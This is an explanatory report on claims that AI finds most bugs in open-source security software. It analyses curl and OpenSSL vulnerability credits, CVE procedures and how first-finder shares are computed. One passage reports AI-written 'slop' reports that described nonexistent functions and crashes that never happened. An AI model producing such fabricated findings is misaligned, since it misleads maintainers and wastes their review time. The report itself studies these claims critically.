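# Reports that AI finds most of the bugs in open-source security software

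## How a bug becomes a counted vulnerability

Since late 2025, maintainers of open-source software and companies that sell AI security tools have reported that AI systems find a large part of the newly disclosed security flaws in mature, heavily checked programs. The simplest version of the claim is that AI found most of a project's recent vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to break a security property of the software, such as by reading private data or running code on someone else's computer. In the best-known case, one company reported that its AI system had found all twelve flaws in a single round of announcements for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

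People cite such figures to show what AI can do. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser within two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. That fraction gives a sense of scale but not the share of any year's flaws that AI found, because it compares two weeks of one model's work with a year of work by everyone.

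The same figures are also a warning to defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. Anthropic wrote that attackers could gain the most from such tools in the short term if AI companies released them carelessly, and that the transition might be tumultuous in any case. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) recounts that the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about the model. Both Claude models were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

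A percentage of AI finds is a count of public records, not a direct measure of AI's skill at finding flaws. A flaw gets a public record only after somebody has searched for it, reported it and persuaded the maintainers that it matters. Whether it then counts as an AI find depends on a line of text about who found it.

### Searching, before AI and with it

Code review is the oldest way to look for flaws. A programmer reads their own or a colleague's source code and checks it for mistakes. Fuzzing automates part of the search by feeding a program generated inputs until it fails. A static analyser examines the code without running it and flags constructions that resemble known kinds of error. Projects with money or a sponsor can pay a security firm for an audit. Many software makers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid report. Mosk counts about 7,200 external people and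 teams with at least one credited vulnerability in 2024.

Fuzzers and static analysers produce large numbers of candidate bugs, many of them false positives. Human experts therefore still had to sort the candidates, prove that a flaw was real and repair it, according to *SoK*, a survey of AI capability in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

An AI model by itself takes in text and produces text. To search a codebase, it needs a harness, which is software that selects code, runs tools, checks possible bugs and writes reports. The harness can be simple. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, the one Anthropic used for Mythos Preview consisted of an isolated container, a copy of Anthropic's coding agent running the model, and a single paragraph asking for a security vulnerability. The model then reads the source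 code, identifies where it might fail, tests those places in the running program and writes a report with a demonstration of the fault.

A fuzzer tries huge numbers of inputs to find ones that break the program. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 can instead work out from the logic of the code which input would break it, or look at an old fix and search for places where the same mistake survives. Anthropic is describing its own product, but Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has seen the second technique in use. He writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that whenever curl announces a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers immediately run the fixes through their models to find similar errors or gaps in the repair.

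AI has not displaced the older tools. Anthropic's testers gave Opus 4.6 debuggers and fuzzers, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Automatic checks help most with errors in how a program handles memory. Such an error tends to crash the program or set off a memory checker, so, as Mosk explains, a model can propose a flaw and verify it with almost no effort. No automatic test can confirm a missing permission check in the same way, because someone first has to know who should have permission.

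The output of any of these searches is a finding, meaning a candidate flaw that a person or tool has put forward but the maintainers have not yet judged.

### One flaw in curl

curl is a command-line tool and library for transferring data over the internet, and it makes a convenient example because the project publishes its procedure and, once it has dealt with them, the reports it receives. One flaw from 2026 bears the identifier CVE-2026-10536. It sat in a rarely used option for declaring that one HTTP/2 transfer depends on another. Under a certain sequence of calls, the library gave back a block of memory and later tried to modify it as though it still owned it, an error that programmers call a use-after-free. Joshua Rogers of the AI security company AISLE reported it on 20 May 2026, as curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) records.

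At that time, reports went to curl privately through the website HackerOne. The project had stopped paying bounties in January 2026 and briefly moved its reports to GitHub, which hosts its code. *curl security moves again* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) then announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March. Only the reporter and the security team can see a private report while work on it continues. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven experienced maintainers who took less than an hour on average to first respond to a report.

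The maintainers then decide whether a finding is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or no bug at all. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 findings that it described as vulnerabilities. According to daniel.haxx.se, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs. They judged the last one plainly wrong, since the proposed patch would have introduced the weakness it warned of. The confirmation rate, the share of reported findings that the maintainers accept as vulnerabilities, was therefore 11 per cent, although 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something worth fixing.

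A security bug can be fixed without being counted as a vulnerability. In December 2025 curl fixed an error in how it matched security certificates to host names that begin with a dot. The maintainers thought the conditions for an attack were so unlikely that they rated the problem below their lowest severity level and gave it no public identifier. The reporter appealed, and the appeal body sided with curl in June 2026, according to Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se. Stenberg argues for restraint because each published vulnerability creates work for security teams everywhere, and curl's library runs in about thirty billion installations. His argument is reasonable, but it also means that the total depends partly on whether the maintainers think a flaw justifies that work.

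Rogers's finding passed, and the maintainers rated it Low. curl uses four severity levels, from Low to Critical, and declines to use CVSS, the numerical scoring system common elsewhere. Other organisations add scores anyway. The database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists this flaw as "critical", with a score of 9.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-10536*, 2026). The curl team's rating is probably the better guide to the danger, because the team knows how few applications use the affected option. But someone counting the critical vulnerabilities that AI has found would include or exclude this one depending on whose rating they used.

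An accepted vulnerability gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry that gives one disclosed vulnerability a standard identifier. The organisations authorised to assign these identifiers are called CVE Numbering Authorities, or issuers for short, and are often the vendors or projects themselves. curl is its own issuer. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability by its harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, a definition that issuers are expected to apply with judgement. The rules also affect how many records a report yields. Issuers should consider whether two problems could be fixed independently, and should treat conditions that cause a flaw only in combination as one vulnerability.

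The advisory and the CVE record can each carry a credit line naming who found the flaw. For CVE-2026-10536, curl's advisory has "Reported-by: Joshua Rogers (Aisle Research)". OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-10536*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists him as "FINDER". The company's own page, AISLE's *CVE-2026-10536*, has the heading "Discovered by AISLE" and also credits Rogers as finder. None of these credits mentions an AI system, though the CVE Program's record format has a role for tools as well as for finders and reporters.

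Credits are optional in that format, and by Mosk's count the official record names a finder for fewer than half of all CVEs. Maintainers have little reason to ask for more detail about who found a bug or how. In his advice to reporters on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that it rarely matters to a security team whether someone stumbled on a flaw, read every line of the source or had an AI point it out. The team wants to know whether the problem is real and how serious it is.

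In the last step, curl warns the makers of open-source operating systems up to a week before the release, then ships the fixed version together with the advisory. Here the fix was to remove the feature. Version 8.21.0 came out on 24 June 2026 with fixes for eighteen vulnerabilities, a record for one curl release. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) lists 1 June as the date curl reserved the identifier and 3 July as the date the CVE record was published. A tally for June would therefore include the flaw if it used the dates of curl's advisories, but not if it used CVE publication dates.

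curl changed the first half of this process on 26 October 2026 because of the pressure of incoming reports. It now asks people to post suspected Low and Medium flaws openly in its GitHub issue tracker and keeps only High and Critical ones private. Each open report carries one label while the maintainers assess it and another once they have decided. A flaw like Rogers's would now be public from the first day, and outsiders could argue about it before the maintainers decided.

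### The first-finder share

The claim that AI found most of a project's vulnerabilities is a claim about a fraction. Take all the vulnerabilities that the project disclosed in some period and sort them by credited first finder. Let *A* be the number credited to AI systems, *H* the number credited to humans or to older tools such as fuzzers, and *U* the number for which nobody knows the finder. Then

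first-finder share = *A* / (*A* + *H* + *U*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project disclosed twenty vulnerabilities. Six are credited to an AI system, two are credited to a person, and twelve have no credit line. The AI share is 6 / 20, or 30 per cent, of all the entries, but 6 / 8, or 75 per cent, of those with a credit line. Both calculations are correct, and a headline writer could say that AI found three quarters of the project's flaws or fewer than a third.

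AI's true share could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if humans found all twelve unattributed flaws, to 90 per cent (18 of 20), if AI found them all. The credits alone cannot narrow that range, whose width is *U* divided by the total, here 60 percentage points. The 75 per cent figure would be right only if AI also found nine of the twelve unattributed flaws, the same proportion as among the attributed ones. There is no particular reason to expect that, because a company selling an AI scanner wants credit for its finds, while a software maker that finds a flaw in its own code may credit nobody.

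Even when every finder is known, the fraction of bugs first found by AI gives every flaw equal weight, regardless of severity. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's scanner, reported a use-after-free bug in curl that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl project rated it High and moved its next release up by two weeks, according to Stenberg on daniel.haxx.se. The fraction counts this bug the same as the one in the forgotten HTTP/2 option.

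The first-finder share also counts only the first report of each bug. It leaves out rediscovery, when a second searcher independently finds the same flaw, so a human who would have reported a bug a week after the AI did adds nothing to *H*. The share also differs from recall, the fraction of the vulnerabilities present in the code that a searcher finds. In the invented project, the AI's six finds would be a recall of 24 per cent if the code had contained 25 vulnerabilities before the search, and 3 per cent if it had contained 200, but the first-finder share would be 30 per cent in both cases. Lbath and colleagues chose to grade AI systems by how many of their reported results hold up because maintainers can check each finding they receive, but nobody has a list of the flaws that a system missed.

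## OpenSSL: the claim of twelve out of twelve

On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project published twelve vulnerabilities in a single release. AISLE, the company whose researcher reported the HTTP/2 flaw in curl, announced the same day that its AI system had found all of them. OpenSSL is a hard target. AISLE cites industry estimates that it encrypts at least two thirds of the world's internet traffic, and people have searched its code for decades. The project credits the finder of each vulnerability in a "Found by" line, so anyone can check AISLE's count.

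### Three of four, then twelve of twelve

AISLE began testing its system on OpenSSL in late summer 2025. On 30 September, OpenSSL published the first results, which were three vulnerabilities. *Vulnerabilities 3.4*, OpenSSL's list for that version, credits all three to Stanislav Fort of AISLE. OpenSSL rated two of them Moderate. In one, a malformed message could make OpenSSL read and write outside its memory buffer during password-based decryption. The other was a timing difference in a signature routine that might have let an attacker recover a private key. The third, rated Low, could only cause a crash.

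At that point four OpenSSL vulnerabilities had identifiers beginning with CVE-2025, so AISLE could claim three of four. The fourth, described in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, came from a copy-and-paste error that made a command mark a certificate as trusted for a use the operator had asked to reject. OpenSSL had already fixed that one in version 3.5.1 and fixed AISLE's three in 3.5.4, so AISLE's three were the whole September batch.

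The January batch was four times as large. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* rates one of the twelve High, one Moderate and ten Low. The total was briefly smaller, until Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]* added two vulnerabilities in a corrected notice.

The High-severity bug was in code that reads encrypted messages in the CMS format, which is used for secure email, among other things. OpenSSL copied a value from the incoming message into a fixed-size space without checking that it fitted. It did this before checking whether the message was genuine, so an attacker needed no key to trigger the overflow, which could crash the program and might have allowed remote code execution. The Moderate bug was a similar missing check in code that reads PKCS#12 files, which people mostly use to store their own private keys. One of the Low bugs made a command-line tool sign or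 verify only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file without reporting an error, and several others could only crash a program.

AISLE dates three of these mistakes to between 1998 and 2000, and says that one, CVE-2026-22796, is older than OpenSSL, which inherited it from a 1990s library called SSLeay. OpenSSL's list is consistent with this, since exactly three of the twelve affect version 1.0.2, the oldest that the project still supports. Other mistakes were recent, such as two of the Low vulnerabilities, which affect nothing older than versions 3.3 and 3.5.

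AISLE then combined the two rounds. Ten of the January identifiers begin with CVE-2025, so the company claimed 13 of the 14 vulnerabilities numbered 2025 and presented this as its own and AI's record for OpenSSL that year. The count is correct, but the year in an identifier is not always the year of publication. OpenSSL's lists show six vulnerabilities published during 2025, of which AISLE found three. The others were the copy-and-paste error, one rated High that Apple found, and one rated Low that two Red Hat employees found. These last two have identifiers beginning with CVE-2024, so AISLE's count leaves them out.

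AISLE says that its staff choose which software to examine, oversee the system and improve it, but do not look for vulnerabilities themselves. The system scans the code, sorts the candidates, builds a demonstration attack if needed, and writes and tests a patch. For prominent projects, AISLE's staff also review the reports and patches, though the company says they rarely change anything. Outsiders can check little of this. AISLE says that OpenSSL accepted patches from its AI system in five cases, and OpenSSL does credit AISLE employees with writing or co-writing five of the twelve fixes.

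### The "Found by" lines for January

OpenSSL credits at least one person from AISLE for each of the twelve vulnerabilities. Fort is named on eight, alone on five and with one or two others on three. Luigino Camastra, also of AISLE, is the only person named on the other four. OpenSSL names no AI system for any of the twelve, so the credits confirm that AISLE found the vulnerabilities but not how, or how much a model, its harness or the people running them contributed.

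Only CVE-2025-11187, the Moderate one, has a finder from elsewhere. OpenSSL lists Fort, his colleague Petr Šimeček and a researcher called Hamza, of Metadust. If each vulnerability counts as one unit of credit, shared equally among the people named, AISLE gets two thirds of this one and all of the other eleven:

11 + 2/3 = 11.67 of 12, or 97 per cent.

Splitting credit by organisation instead of by person would give AISLE 11.5 of 12, or 96 per cent. Crediting only the first finder still gives 12 of 12, because AISLE says that Hamza reported the problem 33 days after it did, which makes his report a rediscovery. The January claim holds up well under all three methods.

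### The later releases

The pattern did not last for AISLE. The table covers OpenSSL's announcements from January to August 2026. "Split credit" divides the credit for each vulnerability equally among everyone named. The last column counts the vulnerabilities for which OpenSSL names Anthropic or OpenAI, either as a finder's employer or as a collaborator.

| Announced in 2026 | Vulnerabilities | AISLE named | AISLE's split credit | Anthropic or OpenAI named |
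|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 12 (1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low) | 12 | 11.67 (97%) | 0 |
| 13 March | 1 (Low) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 April | 7 (1 Moderate, 6 Low) | 5 | 2.96 (42%) | 1 |
| 9 June | 18 (1 High, 5 Moderate, 12 Low) | 2 | 1.33 (7%) | 8 |
| 5 August | 1 (Low) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 August | 1 (Low) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 August | 9 (3 Moderate, 6 Low) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 19 | 15.96 (33%) | 12 |

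The March vulnerability went to Viktor Dukhovni, who also writes many of the project's fixes. In April AISLE was still on five of seven, but it was the only finder of just two. It shared one with Alex Gaynor of Anthropic. On the remaining two, OpenSSL names eight people and six people respectively, with one AISLE employee on each. AISLE's split credit for the month is therefore

2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1/8 + 1/6 = 2.96 of 7.

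For the same release, AISLE's share is 71 per cent if every vulnerability that credits it is counted in full, and 42 per cent if credit is split equally among the people named. Neither method is obviously fairer. Splitting by person favours whoever lists the most colleagues. On the vulnerability with six names, three researchers from the Chinese company Tencent get half the credit and AISLE's one researcher gets a sixth, though each company may have sent a single report.

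The full notice of 9 June from OpenSSL (2026) dates nearly every report, so we can see who reported first. AISLE was first on one of the eighteen flaws. The other flaw credited to AISLE is a memory error in checking a server's certificate status. A researcher at the University of Illinois reported it on 17 March, AISLE on 26 March and Nvidia on 30 March. AISLE gets a third of the credit for that flaw if credit is split among the reporters, and none if only the first finder is counted.

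OpenSSL credits Anthropic on eight of the June vulnerabilities, including the one rated High. The credit for that one reads "Thai Duong (Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research)" and is the only June credit that names an AI model. Gaynor is credited on the other seven. He was the sole finder of five, and someone else had reported the remaining two more than a month before he did.

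The finders credited in August were different again. On 5 August OpenSSL (2026) announced a memory leak that Bhabani Sankar Das and Zhenzhe Shao had reported separately, four days apart. Eight days later OpenSSL credited another to Filipe Casal of the security firm Trail of Bits "in collaboration with OpenAI". Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, credited two more to Casal and OpenAI, among nine vulnerabilities whose finders also included Amazon Web Services, Red Hat and a professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, who was credited alone.

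 That last one belongs to Billy Brumley, who reported the problem alone and also wrote the fix.

Das may have found more OpenSSL vulnerabilities over the summer than anyone else. OpenSSL credits him, without an affiliation, on six between June and August, and credits AISLE on two. The notices do not indicate whether he used AI.

In late September OpenSSL fixed fourteen more vulnerabilities. *OpenSSLの脆弱性* (面, 2026), a Japanese security notice, lists one as High, one as Moderate and twelve as Low. The High one could leak the contents of memory unencrypted, according to The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026). Version 4.1.1, released on 1 December, fixed sixteen vulnerabilities, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

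It is harder to tell whether the pattern lasted for AI in general. From March to August, OpenSSL's credit lines named AISLE, Anthropic or OpenAI on 18 of 37 vulnerabilities, or 49 per cent. That is a large share for three companies, but it doesn't measure AI's share. An Anthropic employee can find a bug by reading code, and the finders of any of the other 19 could have used a commercial model. The credit lines alone leave most of the 37 in the "unknown" part of the first-finder fraction.

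Rediscovery also became more common. In January, one of twelve vulnerabilities had a second, independent reporter. In June, six of eighteen did, and on 25 August, four of nine. The most likely explanation is that AISLE had little competition when it searched in autumn 2025, but many people were searching the same code by the following summer.

### How much a perfect score can prove

Suppose that AISLE finds a fixed share *p* of all the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL discloses, and that the January twelve are a random sample of them. The chance that all twelve are AISLE's is then *p*¹². If *p* were one half, that chance would be 1 in 4,096, so a share as low as that looks implausible. The usual 95 per cent interval keeps every value of *p* that would give a perfect score at least 2.5 per cent of the time. Solving

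*p*¹² = 0.025

gives *p* = 0.735. The interval runs from about 74 per cent to 100 per cent.

The later releases contradict that calculation. If AISLE's true share had been 74 per cent, the chance of it being credited with only two of the eighteen June vulnerabilities would have been about one in twenty million. Even the combined share of all three AI companies, 49 per cent, is far below the interval. The formula is correct, but it assumes a random sample, which the January batch was not.

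AISLE ran one system over OpenSSL and sent in its results over a few months, and the project fixed them together. The twelve vulnerabilities are therefore not a random sample, which would need twelve separate draws, each with the same chance of turning up an AISLE find. If AISLE had picked a different library that autumn, most of its twelve would have been missing from the OpenSSL release, which might have contained one vulnerability credited to Hamza.

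The twelve bugs are also related. Three of Camastra's four are the same mistake, using data without first checking its type, in OpenSSL's code for timestamps, PKCS#12 files and an older message format called PKCS#7. A searcher who has found one such mistake knows what to look for next. If the twelve held only as much information as four independent draws, the lower end of the interval would drop to 40 per cent. If the whole batch is one draw, because one team's decision to search produced all of it, the lower end is 2.5 per cent, and we know almost nothing about the true share.

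The January release is well known because its score was perfect. Computing an interval from a release chosen for its striking result gives too high a figure, just as judging a footballer by his best match overrates him. Nobody cites the March release, which had one vulnerability and no AISLE credit, but it is equally part of the record.

AISLE could have found all twelve vulnerabilities announced in January and still missed most of those in OpenSSL. Of the 37 vulnerabilities announced from March to August, 36 affected version 3.6, the newest in January. Unless a later patch introduced some of them, version 3.6 contained at least 48 vulnerabilities just before the January release, so AISLE's twelve were at most a quarter of the total. Including the seven later ones also credited to AISLE raises its count to 19 of 48, or 40 per cent. Both figures are upper limits on the share AISLE found, since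 the September and December releases fixed more vulnerabilities and nobody knows how many remain. AISLE acknowledged in January that it could not tell what share of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities it had found, because the total was unknown.

### Whether OpenSSL was an easy target

Some readers of AISLE's announcement took the result as evidence of OpenSSL's poor condition more than of AI's ability. One argued that the code is in bad shape for something so widely used, and repeated a remark that none of the twelve vulnerabilities applies to BoringSSL, a fork (copy) of OpenSSL that Google has developed separately since 2014. If Google's version had none of these problems, AISLE may have been searching a neglected codebase rather than a hardened one.

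OpenSSL's list of affected versions makes the remark plausible, but it also weakens the argument. Google made its copy while version 1.0.2 was in development. Nine of the twelve vulnerabilities do not affect that version, so BoringSSL could hardly have inherited them. They are in code that OpenSSL added or changed after the two projects separated. The other three, in an output filter, PKCS#12 decryption and the PKCS#7 code, are old enough to have been in the copy. Whether BoringSSL has them depends on whether Google kept the functions concerned. A score of none out of twelve would therefore mostly reflect the date of the split and the features each project chose to have, and would not show that Google's programmers had caught mistakes that OpenSSL's had missed.

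A milder version of the objection is more convincing. Seven of the twelve are in code for reading stored keys, signed or encrypted messages and timestamps, not in the code that sets up ordinary encrypted web connections. OpenSSL explained several Low ratings by noting that few applications use the feature or would accept such a file from a stranger. AISLE describes OpenSSL as among the most audited cryptographic libraries in the world. That description probably fits its central parts better than its outlying ones, which have probably had much less attention. Other people found dozens more vulnerabilities there within months, which supports this view.

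AISLE responds to doubts about the quality of its finds by arguing that OpenSSL is strict about assigning CVEs. The maintainers reject many reports and fix other problems without assigning an identifier, so even a Low rating means that sceptical outsiders accepted the problem as a real vulnerability. AISLE says it tested on live projects for this reason, having found no benchmark hard enough. The maintainers' acceptance is a good answer to the suspicion that the twelve were trivial or invented. It does not settle how hard they were to find, because maintainers judge what a flaw could do, not how much skill it took to notice. The age of the oldest three is better evidence of difficulty, since anyone could have reported them during a quarter of a century and nobody did.

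Comparing OpenSSL with other software would help show how much the finds reflect the searcher's skill and how much they reflect weak code. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that wolfSSL, a competing encryption library, fixed roughly a dozen vulnerabilities, including high-severity ones, at about the same time as OpenSSL's September release. OpenSSL is at least not alone in having large batches of vulnerabilities to fix. The reader who raised BoringSSL considered AISLE's finds in curl more impressive than those in OpenSSL.

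## What maintainers of curl, Linux, Firefox and other projects report

The OpenSSL figures come from credit lines, with little comment from the people who handled the reports. curl also publishes its credits, and Stenberg, a maintainer, has written about the incoming reports throughout the period, so for this one project readers can compare his statements about AI with the vulnerabilities he later published.

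### Invalid reports and the end of the bounty

Many of the AI-written reports that curl received in 2025 were worthless. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for a talk, Stenberg examines one that placed the bug in a function that did not exist and described a debugging session and a crash that never happened. Developers call such reports "slop". They took up maintainers' time because they sounded confident and looked professional, so someone had to check the code before rejecting one.

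curl was also paying for valid reports, which gave people a reason to send in whatever a chatbot produced. The bounty had rewarded 81 discoveries with more than $90,000 over seven years, according to AISLE. The project shut it down on 1 February 2026.

AI tools were finding real flaws in the same period. AISLE (2026) says its system made 29 valid findings in curl in autumn 2025, five of which became CVEs. In the 13 December 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg counted six reports for the week. Two were clearly slop, and one was a real problem that became the third vulnerability waiting for the January release. He added that AI-powered tools had discovered all three vulnerabilities.

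AI would have seemed a nuisance to anyone reading curl's inbox that winter, yet it appeared to have found all three vulnerabilities then on the project's pending list. The list had grown to six by the time version 8.18.0 came out in January, and AISLE had found three of the six.

### More reports, and better ones

In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had been receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate since it returned to HackerOne in March. The 2025 rate was already more than double that of earlier years. He said slop was no longer a problem. The maintainers were confirming 15 to 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024, before the AI reports began. Almost every report now used AI to some degree.

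Another 43 per cent or so of reports in the earlier part of 2026 described an ordinary bug, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Together, the two figures suggest that nearly 60 per cent of reports described a problem worth fixing.

Better models are the obvious explanation for the improvement, but the bounty had ended only a month earlier, which presumably drove away some of the people who had been sending slop for money. The end of the bounty cannot explain why the number of reports doubled, because removing the reward should have reduced it.

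By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). He was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. He had to verify each claim and judge its importance. For a real vulnerability, he also had to write a patch, find when the mistake entered the code and draft an advisory.

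### One vulnerability from Mythos

In May, curl also got its first results from Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract and waited for weeks, and eventually someone who already had access ran the scan for him.

The report arrived on 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of checking, the curl security team accepted one, which it expected to rate Low. Three of the others were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, hardly any of which were false positives.

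Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. But in the same post he wrote that AI analysers find security flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser, and that projects that had never used AI analysers would probably find a huge number of flaws with them.

The scan was a poor test of the model because other AI tools had already scanned the same code. Stenberg names AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security as the main ones. Their reports had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more CVEs. He points out that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. A model that finds one vulnerability after those fixes might have found many if it had gone first.

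AISLE says that Stenberg's post about Mythos prompted a lot of research on curl. The next release, on 24 June, fixed a record eighteen vulnerabilities. By AISLE's count, it found six of them, the next most successful AI company found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. One of AISLE's six let curl reuse a connection after the user had changed the certificate or key for it. The flaw had been in released versions since March 2001, and AISLE calls it the oldest vulnerability ever reported in curl.

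Such counts can change when others repeat them. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that AISLE and others found eighteen issues in addition to the one from Mythos. But Stenberg had scheduled the Mythos flaw for the same release, so it should be one of the eighteen.

### AISLE's six in August, then a serious flaw from Anthropic

The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. On 24 August, nine days before the next release, Stenberg wrote that only three vulnerabilities were pending. Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities, and Codex Security showed an empty list.

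According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE then ran its own system on curl and began reporting flaws the same day. On 25 August Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". By the time version 8.22.0 came out on 2 September, the maintainers had accepted six of AISLE's reports as vulnerabilities, all rated Low.

Fort argues that the comparison was unusually clean because Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE started, and the curl team, not AISLE, decided which findings counted. These points make the result better evidence than most company announcements. It also shows that an empty list from a leading model did not prove that curl was free of vulnerabilities.

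The six-to-zero score is weaker evidence of how the systems rank. Stenberg did not say in his message how long the other tools had run or what instructions they had been given. AISLE could also choose when to publicize its results, and it probably would not have announced a scan that found nothing.

The ranking looked different after 15 September, when Luna Tong reported the use-after-free bug that led curl to bring its next release forward. It was the first High-severity flaw curl had published since October 2023. According to Stenberg, Tong found it with Anthropic's new scanning service, which "presumably" used the company's models. If the flaw was already in the code in late August, AISLE's search also missed it.

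Version 8.23.0 fixed that flaw on 14 October, along with 23 others. Two days later the maintainers had confirmed another five, according to *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026. Then about ten new reports a day arrived for several days. Stenberg's next newsletter reports that by 24 October the number of confirmed vulnerabilities had reached thirteen and the project had decided to handle Low and Medium flaws in public.

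Stenberg enrolled curl in Anthropic's scanning service because of the High-severity find. The first batch of 45 findings contained so many trivial ones that he considered leaving if that continued. In *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, he counted eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, planned for 9 December.

In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in late May he raised that to at least 60. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81.

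### AISLE's share of each curl release

The share of curl's vulnerabilities credited to AISLE varies widely by release. The table counts a vulnerability fully toward AISLE's share if curl credits an AISLE researcher.

| curl release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities | Found by AISLE | AISLE's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0, January | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| The two spring releases | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 8.21.0, 24 June | 18 | 6 | 33% |
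| 8.22.0, 2 September | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 8.23.0, 14 October | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Total | 70 | 33 | 47% |

The spring row is an inference. In late May Stenberg wrote that the twelve vulnerabilities then pending would bring the year's total to thirty, so curl had published eighteen by then, six of them in January. As for AISLE, Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, gives its total up to 14 October as 35. Its announcements account for all of them without the spring releases:

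5 (autumn 2025) + 6 (June) + 6 (September) + 18 (October) = 35.

Three of the autumn five were in the January release, and the other two came out in 2025.

AISLE's September share also depends on whether wcurl, a small companion tool, counts as part of curl. Stenberg's *curl 8.22.0* advisories (2026) cover ten vulnerabilities, and leaving out the one in wcurl raises AISLE's share from 60 to 67 per cent. The July pause probably raised the share too. Nobody outside the project could submit a report for 31 days of the 70-day release cycle, so AISLE added its late burst of reports to a short list.

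October's 75 per cent, by contrast, followed a commissioned audit. AISLE (2026), a press release with the figure as its headline, says that Stenberg had asked the company for a comprehensive security review. He announced the finished review on the day of the curl release as the project's fifth official outside audit. A company that has just completed such an audit should have found a large share of the vulnerabilities in that release, with or without AI. AISLE says the audit produced 24 CVEs, of which eighteen were published that day. The curl release also contained 24 vulnerabilities, but the two sets only partly overlap.

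Stenberg writes that AISLE has found more curl vulnerabilities than any other group or person, and he praises the accuracy of its findings and the skilled people behind them. But, as with OpenSSL, no single curl release fairly represents the year.

AISLE's share leaves out vulnerabilities that others found with AI. In the June release, AISLE's six finds and the five other AI finds it listed make up 11 of 18, or 61 per cent. In September, curl credits one more vulnerability to a member of Microsoft's "Autonomous Code Security" team. If that team used AI, as its name suggests, the AI companies' share was at least seven of ten. In October, Anthropic found the High-severity flaw and at least one other, which brings the share to at least 20 of 24, or 83 per cent. These are minimums, since the remaining finders may also have used AI.

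### Finding a flaw and writing the report

In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote on 22 October that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months and that "every single one had AI involved to some extent". This goes further than any of the counts above. It describes AI involvement in reports, but someone could easily turn it into the claim that AI now finds all of curl's bugs.

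He is saying that AI was involved in the reports, though, and he judges this mostly by their language, length and level of detail. Reporters rarely say which tool they used, and he does not ask. A report would show the same signs if a researcher noticed the flaw while reading the code, then asked a chatbot to write it up in good English.

AI probably found most of the flaws reported to Stenberg, rather than only describing them, but he has not counted how many. He receives duplicate reports so detailed that he doubts people could have written them, which makes sense if several researchers run similar tools on the same code. Many reports describe strange sequences of calls or combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. People tend to report problems they run into, but a model can work through combinations that nobody has tried.

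In December 2025 he made a narrower statement, that AI-powered tools had *discovered* the three pending vulnerabilities. This is more useful for measuring AI's share because it gives the number of bugs he credits AI with finding.

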